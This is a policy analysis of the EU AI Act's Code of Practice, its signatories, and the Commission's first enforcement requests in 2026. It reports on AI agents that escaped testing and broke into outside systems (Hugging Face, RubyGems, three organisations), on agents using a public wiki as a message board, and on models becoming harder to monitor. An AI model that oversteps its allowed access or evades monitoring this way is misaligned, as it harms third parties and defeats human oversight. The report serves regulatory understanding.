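Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, explains that Meta could not normally use the Act's open-source exemption above that level. Publishing a frontier model's weights therefore does not normally exempt its developer from the Act.

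Meta and four Chinese providers have also published training-data summaries. Signing is a poor predictor of how well a company meets this duty, since researchers gave their highest grade to the summary from the Swiss AI Initiative, which is not on the list of signatories.

It is unclear what evidence xAI has given the AI Office on transparency and copyright.

### A common rule with gaps

The Code is closer to a common safety rule than one would expect from its modest number of signatories, because its safety chapter covers Mistral and nearly all the leading American developers, including xAI, which signed only that chapter. The AI Office can therefore compare these companies' safety frameworks and reports, even though each company sets its own risk tiers.

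The largest gap in the Code's coverage is in open-weight models. Mistral and some other signatories release such models, but Meta and the main Chinese developers do not follow the Code. The Code mostly covers models that companies keep behind access they control, so it offers less for open-weight models, where mistakes are hardest to correct because the developer cannot recall the weights.

xAI's partial signature has costs and benefits. It brought a company with a mixed record on safety disclosure into the safety chapter, which was probably better than losing it altogether. But the drafters meant the chapters to cover different duties, and a company that can drop the one it dislikes has less reason to accept a compromise. If several large developers had followed xAI, the copyright chapter would have applied mainly to companies that had little objection to it. So far none has.

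Meta's refusal does less damage to the Code than it would to a purely voluntary pledge, because Meta still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55. The harder problem is keeping compliance through the Code and compliance by other means equally demanding. If Meta can satisfy the AI Office with less testing or disclosure than the Code requires, signatories will have a reason to leave, or to reject a stricter version when the Code is reviewed. If the AI Office insists on the Code's exact measures, Meta's legal right to comply in another way will have little practical value.

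## Applying the Code before it could be enforced, August 2025 to July 2026

For a year from 2 August 2025, model providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The AI Office offered companies informal contact, and in 2026 it gained a panel of outside experts and a forum with signatories. The Commission put off work on standards for general-purpose models, so the Code may be in use until at least 2030. Several companies rewrote their safety documents to fit the Code, but there is much less evidence that they changed how they test or release models.

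### Duties without penalties

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine providers. As Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it also could not formally demand information, evaluate a model, require access to one or order a company to fix a problem. Article 53 already obliged providers to give the AI Office documentation on request, but the Commission could do little if a provider ignored a request.

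The AI Office therefore depended on cooperation. The European Commission said the office was available to any current or potential provider. There seems to be no public record of the office's exchanges with companies, so outsiders cannot tell which companies took part or what advice they got.

An advantage of informal contact is that a company can admit its tests are weak without handing over evidence for a fine. But the lack of penalties let companies put off costly work. Many seem to have done so, since researchers found very few training-data summaries until around the start of enforcement. The number then rose, partly because of new model releases.

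### A forum for signatories and a panel of experts

The AI Office announced the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The taskforce, which signatories established and the AI Office chairs, is meant to help companies apply the Code coherently. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members.

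Such a forum is useful because much of the Code depends on words like "appropriate". If two companies read the same measure differently, the AI Office can settle on a common reading without reopening the text. By 17 July the Taskforce had met four times. According to CADE, the topics at the latest meeting included using information about models' real-world behaviour to assess their risks.

The arrangement resembles the provider workshops held during the drafting. Companies help interpret rules that apply to them, while rightsholders and civil society groups are not members. Meta is not a member either, although it has the same legal duties and officials may well judge its methods against interpretations it did not help develop.

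On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, which models pose them, and how to evaluate models. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert can lead the office to evaluate the model.

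The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the same day, with members from academia, civil society and industry. The Forum covers the whole Act, including standardisation. Both bodies started ten months after the duties took effect, so they had little chance to influence how companies first applied the Code.

### Standards for models have to wait

The Commission wants to test the Code and gather feedback before it starts work on a harmonised standard to replace it, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025 in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

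In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up their work on AI (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). That work falls under the Commission's existing request and its amendment, which concern high-risk systems. By contrast, as of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have requested any standard for general-purpose models.

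The estimate of 2030 is plausible. The Commission expected the first standards for high-risk AI systems about three years after requesting them. If it waited for the Code's first review in 2027 before requesting standards for general-purpose AI, the same pace would produce the first ones around 2030.

By then the Code would have been in use for five years. Its legal status would still be interim, because following it brings no presumption of conformity, but companies would have to work with it for longer than "interim" suggests. The Code is also likely to influence the standard that replaces it, since the standard's drafters would be learning from companies' experience with the Code.

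One good reason for waiting to write standards is that methods for testing advanced models are still changing quickly, and a standard written in 2025 might have locked some of them in too early. But the Code has no performance indicators, so it is hard to say what result would count as passing a test. Bertuzzi also points out that changes in technology and law could make standards that come so late less relevant.

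### What the Omnibus left alone

Businesses had asked the EU in 2025 to delay the Act, and the AI Omnibus gave them part of what they wanted. The Council approved it on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems and gave member states until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision.

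The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement would start on time. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes formally but otherwise barely changed the rules for these models.

The Code may be one reason the rules for general-purpose models were not postponed as well. Delays in writing standards had helped to justify postponing the high-risk rules, but model providers could not make the same argument as easily because they had the Code.

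### What companies were already doing

Many of the practices in the Code's safety chapter predate it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the University of Oxford, compared companies' documents with a version of the Code that had 16 safety commitments, as the third draft did. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages show only that companies had written about the same subjects. A paragraph about outside testing counts even if the testing would fall short of the Code, and the study is not presented as a measure of compliance.

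Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, and the low scores are a better guide to where the Code asks for something new. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two other researchers reviewed all 780 scores. The median was 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. No company scored above 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk.

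The Code covers all three points. If the same researchers scored the 2026 frameworks on the same criteria, an improvement on these points would be decent evidence that the Code had an effect. No such comparison seems to exist yet.

### New documents written for the law

The companies' own documents provide the most direct evidence of change. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grew out of the Seoul commitments, and its first version dates from February 2025. According to its change log, Microsoft revised it a year later, after the EU finished the Code and California and New York passed laws on advanced AI. The company added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and changed how often it updates the framework.

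Microsoft also now assesses models that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold in the Commission's guidelines. If it does not know the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations, which suggests that its lawyers or engineers worked directly from the EU rules.

Microsoft's framework gives detailed capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. For the new risks, loss of control and manipulation, Microsoft writes only that it is studying methods, although the Code requires measurable tiers for both. Microsoft may have given the AI Office a fuller version, but the public one has no threshold for either risk that an engineer could test against.

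OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarizes the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires and also serves as OpenAI's framework under California law. It commits the company to decide every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need updating. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. This is a serious argument because an influence campaign depends heavily on how people use a model, but the Code calls for both tiers and monitoring. The summary also says OpenAI "may" seek input from independent evaluators, whereas the Code normally requires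 their involvement.

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how it applies the Code. OpenAI writes that for years it has tested models extensively before release, published system cards with major models and brought in outside testers. It presents its new framework as building on its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, and as explaining how its practices fit the law.

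The account contains no example of a test that OpenAI added or a release that it delayed because of the Code. The Code may have had more effect than OpenAI reports, since a company has some reason to present itself as ahead of the law. Still, the new framework also suggests that the effect was small, because OpenAI describes it as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the older one for practices that go further.

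Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored its older policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

| Practice | Before the Code | During the first year | Likely role of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Several companies had one, partly because of Seoul | Fuller versions, some written for regulators | Changed the content more than the existence |
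| Testing and system cards | Established at OpenAI and others | Continued | No visible effect |
| Loss of control as a tracked risk | Missing at Microsoft | Microsoft added it | Shared with California's law |
| Harmful manipulation as a tracked risk | Missing at Microsoft | Microsoft added it; OpenAI's new framework includes it | Probably strong |
| Six-monthly checks of Model Reports | No obvious equivalent | OpenAI committed to them | Strong |

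Changes on manipulation are the best clue to the Code's own influence, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. For most other changes, the effects of the two laws are hard to separate. For example, OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harm that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, the same figures California uses.

### What the scores add

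The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a rough comparison over time. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table leaves out the three Chinese companies, none of which has signed the Code.

| Company | Position on the Code | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
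| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (Google) | C | C | C |
| Meta | Refused | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | F | D |
| Mistral | Signed | – | F | F |

Meta was the only one of the nine to improve, even though it had not signed the Code and signing is one of the indicators. Mistral came last and had still not published a safety framework, though it might have given one to the AI Office. The institute added two indicators on real-world harm and military use, so some overall grades may have fallen for reasons outside the Code's scope.

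The written findings are more informative than the grades. As the EU and US deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. All except xAI had also weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, which the Code evidently did not prevent in its first year.

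*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the public documentation of 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because both the indicators and the list of companies had changed. The Code's signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

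That difference is weak evidence of the Code's effect. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, about two months after the duties began. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign. The index covers public information, while under the Code most documentation goes to regulators and customers. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the index, also helped to draft the Code's transparency chapter.

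The Code has helped outsiders assess AI companies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the external testing of models from eight companies, including Meta and three Chinese developers, with the Code's requirement. But the best evidence of whether companies changed their practices is in the Model Reports, which only the companies and the AI Office can read in full.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

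*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff as the enforcement powers took effect. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Some people may be counted in both figures. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

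Thirty-six people is not as few as it sounds if the drafters were right that the chapter would apply to about five to 15 companies, since that would leave at least two people for each. The companies also have to do most of the testing themselves, and the Scientific Panel can help with difficult questions. Since the summer of 2026, the public, companies that build on models and whistleblowers have each had a channel for reporting problems to the office.

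But a large developer may release several models a year, each with a detailed report, and checking a claim about biological or cyber risk can take specialists weeks. The AI Office's work also includes supervising many AI systems that developers build on their own models.

Gao reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post". OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, so the complaint may be about timing. Benifei wanted the office to use its powers more actively. More staff would help it do so, but it would still learn of some incidents late if it waited for companies to report them.

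The staff can probably read what the companies send and ask sensible questions about it, but they are much less likely to be able to repeat the most important tests on every major model before its release.

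## The first enforcement under the Act, August to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against model providers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By 9 October it had also demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. As of early December it does not appear to have fined a company or ordered one to change anything. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to models that are still in testing, as those in the best-known incidents were.

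### What the Commission can now do

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documentation and other information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The company's information is insufficient, or there may be a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | "Necessary and appropriate"; for safeguards, an evaluation that raised serious concern |
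| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can request everything a provider must document under Articles 53 and 55, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. To evaluate a model, it can appoint independent experts and ask for the model's source code, as the European Commission's *Article 92* explains. The AI Office has also appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser to support its testing work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

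Article 93 is worded a little oddly. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises serious concern, but the text doesn't require such an evaluation before the Commission takes a model off the market. EU law would still require a recall to be proportionate, so the Commission seems unlikely to order one without an evaluation.

Before making an order, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Many companies would probably prefer this to an order, and the Code would be an obvious source of wording for the commitments.

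The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), put the maximum fine at 7% of turnover, but that is the Act's maximum for banned uses of AI.

The EU has gained some access to models without a formal demand. Agence Europe reported that, before August, Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

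### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company may decline to answer, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The AI Act requests may work similarly. Euractiv reported that if a company does not respond, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one.

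One set of questions was about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies protect their models, digitally and physically, from theft by people or AI. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

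The other set, about copyright, went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered the AI Office's earlier informal questions.

Accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had received the copyright questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman who gave the same number for questions on safety, security and training together. Reuters reported that the 30 companies had been asked about safety first and copyright later.

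Mätzler's account helps reconcile these reports, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Few companies make such models, so the figure of 30 probably covers the whole group, with far fewer answering detailed questions about systemic risk.

The safety questions follow the Code more closely than the Act, because Article 55 mentions cybersecurity but not outside evaluators or monitoring a model's use after release. This supports Mätzler's view that the AI Office expects even non-signatories to match the Code.

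Not every provider received a request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. In September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, similarly indicated that the letters had gone mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. Some companies therefore seem to have been treated more leniently at first because they cooperated during the first year. The drawback is that the companies in closest contact probably include those with the most capable models.

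Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies had received requests too. None of the main Chinese developers has signed the Code, so the requests may be the AI Office's first formal contact with some of them.

### When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star, linked the August requests to these incidents, but the Commission did not name the companies it had written to.

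Later reports differ on when the two companies received formal requests. The Commission does not appear to have published the letters or their dates, so the timing has to be inferred from what officials said at different times.

| Date | What was public |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Virkkunen says some developers of the "most advanced" models have received requests, but names none |
| 11 September | Regnier says the Commission is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, without confirming a formal request |
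| 9 October | A news agency reports that the Commission has demanded information from both |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that both received requests after the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient |
| November | A Commission spokesperson describes additional questions to both |

*KI-Angriffe* (2026), the 9 October report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, linked the demand to several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control. The two companies had therefore received requests by that date. They probably received them after 11 September, because Regnier would have had no obvious reason to avoid the question if the letters had already gone out, and voluntary disclosures came first.

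An August date is still possible. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than almost any other provider. In Dublin on 14 October she listed the same three topics as in August (security, external evaluation and monitoring) but did not name any companies or give a date.

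AFP called the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and nobody has reported a finding that either company broke the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" both companies, which suggests more than the evidence supports.

The November questions were more specific. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

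### What the companies had to report

Both companies have signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That deadline would normally apply to a cyberattack on another organisation. Article 55 of the Act requires a report only "without undue delay".

The date of OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the report met the five-day limit. It is also unclear whether Anthropic filed an incident report. Anthropic gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but these may not have included one.

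A second OpenAI incident report concerned its agents' use of DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this use on 5 September, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received the report. Regnier would not say when it had arrived. KIberblick points out that the date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the agents' activity for weeks before confirming it.

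If the five-day limit applied, OpenAI should have filed the report well before 5 September, and it may have done so. But posting messages on a wiki is not clearly a serious incident under the Code, which requires a particular kind of serious harm. OpenAI may have reported it as a precaution. The AI Office has good reason to welcome such reports, even if many turn out to be minor.

A third case apparently came to light independently of the reporting rules. On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. There is no public record of whether OpenAI had told the AI Office.

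Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, which suggests either that some reports were incomplete or that officials suspected there were unreported incidents.

Members of the Scientific Panel had a similar worry. They attended a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October about loss of control, AI that improves itself and the difficulty of monitoring models, according to the European Commission. Euronews reported that the experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported, and that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. Four of the panel's 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped to write the Code.

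The Commission probably cannot fine a company for reporting late in May or July, because the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face took place before it had the power to impose fines. It might be able to fine a company whose report was still missing in August, since the company would arguably have continued to break the rule after that power began.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies may have a more basic defence. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interview, reports that he also thought the law was not written with agents escaping during tests in mind. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

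Several passages in the Act support him, and Pistillo (2025) sets them out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97 states that providers' duties should apply once a model is on the market.

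A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, since a dangerous model threatens the public just as much before its developer starts selling it. But it is hard to find in the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone in the course of business, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accident.

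The Commission has better arguments available, though each has limits.

A provider's duties may depend on which model escaped. The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the original provider as part of the same model, so a company that tests an updated version of a model it already sells may have duties for that version too. Euronews reported that the models in these incidents were not yet on the EU market, but their providers may still have had duties for them if they were new versions of models that were.

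Another argument, from Pistillo, is that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service for its own use. Otherwise, he says, the Act might cover weaker AI systems used inside a company but exempt the most capable ones. He notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Another exemption applies to models developed and used solely for scientific research, but he reads it as too narrow to cover research aimed at products.

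Pistillo's argument is plausible for an agent that does a company's everyday work. It helps the Commission less with an agent in a security test, because he accepts that testing before internal deployment is arguably outside the Act. The definition of putting a system into service also refers to use "in the Union", which could exclude a system that an American company uses only in the United States.

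The Code is clearer than the Act on this point because its duties cover the entire model lifecycle, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted those duties, so the Commission can fairly ask whether they met them. But Pistillo warns against confusing what a provider must do before release with whether the Act covers the model at all, since a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of a law.

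The safest approach for the Commission is probably to wait until the company releases the model. Once a company sells a model that escaped during testing, Article 55 clearly applies, and the company must show that it has assessed and reduced the risk. The escape would be important evidence. Waiting would not help with a model that a company never releases, which is a serious gap if companies keep their most capable models for internal use.

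Virkkunen went further than the official who spoke to Euronews, telling Reuters on 9 October that the Act covers the entire lifecycle of AI models and rejecting the claim that it was already outdated. She said lawmakers had planned for new developments by requiring risk assessments, continued monitoring and the involvement of external experts. The requirement to involve external experts comes mainly from the Code, so part of her defence of the Act relies on a document that companies can refuse to sign.

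It should at least not matter that the incidents involved agents. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, but the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of systems and models broad enough to cover them.

The dispute has not stopped the Commission from asking questions, and neither company is known to have refused to answer. The dispute will matter much more if the Commission tries to fine either company for one of the incidents, because that company could then ask the Court of Justice to decide what the exemption means.

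### Demands for stronger action

Even before the Commission's powers began, researchers and civil society groups wanted it to act quickly. Their letter to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and perhaps start with cyber risks, but not to neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible warning.

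A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission also had political reasons to be careful. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the companies with the most advanced models are American, so strict enforcement of the AI Act would fall mainly on them.

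The Commission's tone hardened after the summer. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically during 2026, as new models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

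According to Uuk's summary, the signatories wanted full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They said the Commission should follow up its requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to develop its own ways of checking companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada had proposed. They expected European companies to benefit from these measures.

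The request for independent checks is the most convincing part of the letter. The Commission has so far relied mostly on what companies tell it. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, but only if it can tell that the answer is misleading. A few evaluations under Article 92 would help the Commission detect misleading answers and give it the evidence it needs to order safeguards.

The demand to go through every step is harder to assess without seeing the companies' replies. If the replies show that OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed the problems, a recall would achieve little. The European Council cannot open a case or impose a fine, but it can give the Commission political support against pressure from Washington, which may be what the signatories mainly wanted.

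Four months after the powers began, the November questions are the Commission's latest known step in these cases. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. This is not especially slow by the EU's standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case in December 2023, against X, and took two years to impose a fine. But AI companies release new models every few months, so a decision that took two years would probably concern models that hardly anyone still used.

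## Laws and pledges that followed the Code, 2025 and 2026

California passed a law on advanced AI less than three months after the Code came out, New York followed in December 2025, and six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. All three overlap with the Code's safety chapter, but there is little evidence that any of their content came from it. The clearest imitation came from the Commission itself, which used the same method for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content.

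### Two state laws and the safety chapter

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

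| | EU Code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Full text for the AI Office, a public summary only where necessary | Full text for the public, with redactions | Public |
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers for four risks | The company describes how it sets thresholds | Much the same as California |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
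| Outside evaluation | Normally required before release | The company describes how it uses third parties | No audit requirement |
| Maximum penalty | None under the Code; 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's law is stricter than the Code about publication. A large developer must publish its whole framework on its website, though it can redact trade secrets and security details. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The EU drafters moved away from full publication.

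The Code's commitments on thresholds and testing are stricter than SB 53's requirements. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, and an approach based mostly on expert judgement might be enough. The company must also disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it could apparently answer "not at all" and still comply.

The incident deadlines are hard to compare because the laws define incidents differently. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and steals data from another company, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer would normally have five days to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under SB 53, the developer would probably not have to report it. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,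 or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a large developer must notify the state within 72 hours of identifying a qualifying incident. Large developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for the oversight.

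SB 53 does better than the AI Act on models that a company never releases. The framework must cover risks from internal use, and large developers must send summaries of any assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act applies to such models.

The AI Act allows much larger fines than California's law. For a company that has only just reached California's revenue threshold, the state's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the AI Act's maximum is at least 3%. An earlier version of the California bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a late analysis from the California Legislature.

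### Where the state laws came from

Most of the resemblance seems to have other causes, because both state bills already had their main features when the Code came out on 10 July 2025. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June. The 8 July version of SB 53 already required published safety protocols, a report for each new model and incident reports within 15 days.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes how Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then set up a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations.

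The committee proposed adding capability thresholds to the bill six days after the Code's publication. The Code may not have influenced the proposal despite the timing, since the committee presented the thresholds as another recommendation of the working group, along with yearly outside audits from 2030. A softer version of the thresholds survived, but the audits were removed.

According to the law's findings, major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as good practice, but not all of them reported consistently. These are the industry frameworks that the Seoul commitments had encouraged and that the EU drafters also used. This older, shared source explains the overlap between the law and the Code at least as well as borrowing does.

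The Code could still have had some influence. Its drafts had been public since November 2024, so anyone working on the state bills could have read them. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel also co-wrote the working group's report and were vice-chairs in the EU drafting, and they could have carried ideas in either direction. But no legislator in either state appears to have named the Code as a source, which makes it hard to separate the Code's influence from that of a fairly small group of experts who work on these questions across jurisdictions.

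California's influence on New York's AI safety law is much easier to show than the Code's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that amendments replaced much of the bill's text with California's, including the definition of the models it covers, and removed a requirement for outside audits. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

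### Can complying with one regime count for another?

California lets developers follow other rules in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are federal. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules is treated as complying with the state's, but breaking those federal rules then violates state law. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office will also be able to approve federal alternatives.

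Neither provision extends to the EU Code. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI had suggested a broader rule under which California would treat companies as compliant if they signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter is the best evidence that the Code featured in California's debate at all, and the state did not adopt the part about the Code. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for American laws, although a company could offer its California documents to the AI Office as part of its evidence.

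A company that operates in all three places may therefore have to report one incident three times, by three deadlines. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which reviews more than 40 regulatory documents, warns more generally that a single AI decision can break several laws and lead to cumulative penalties.

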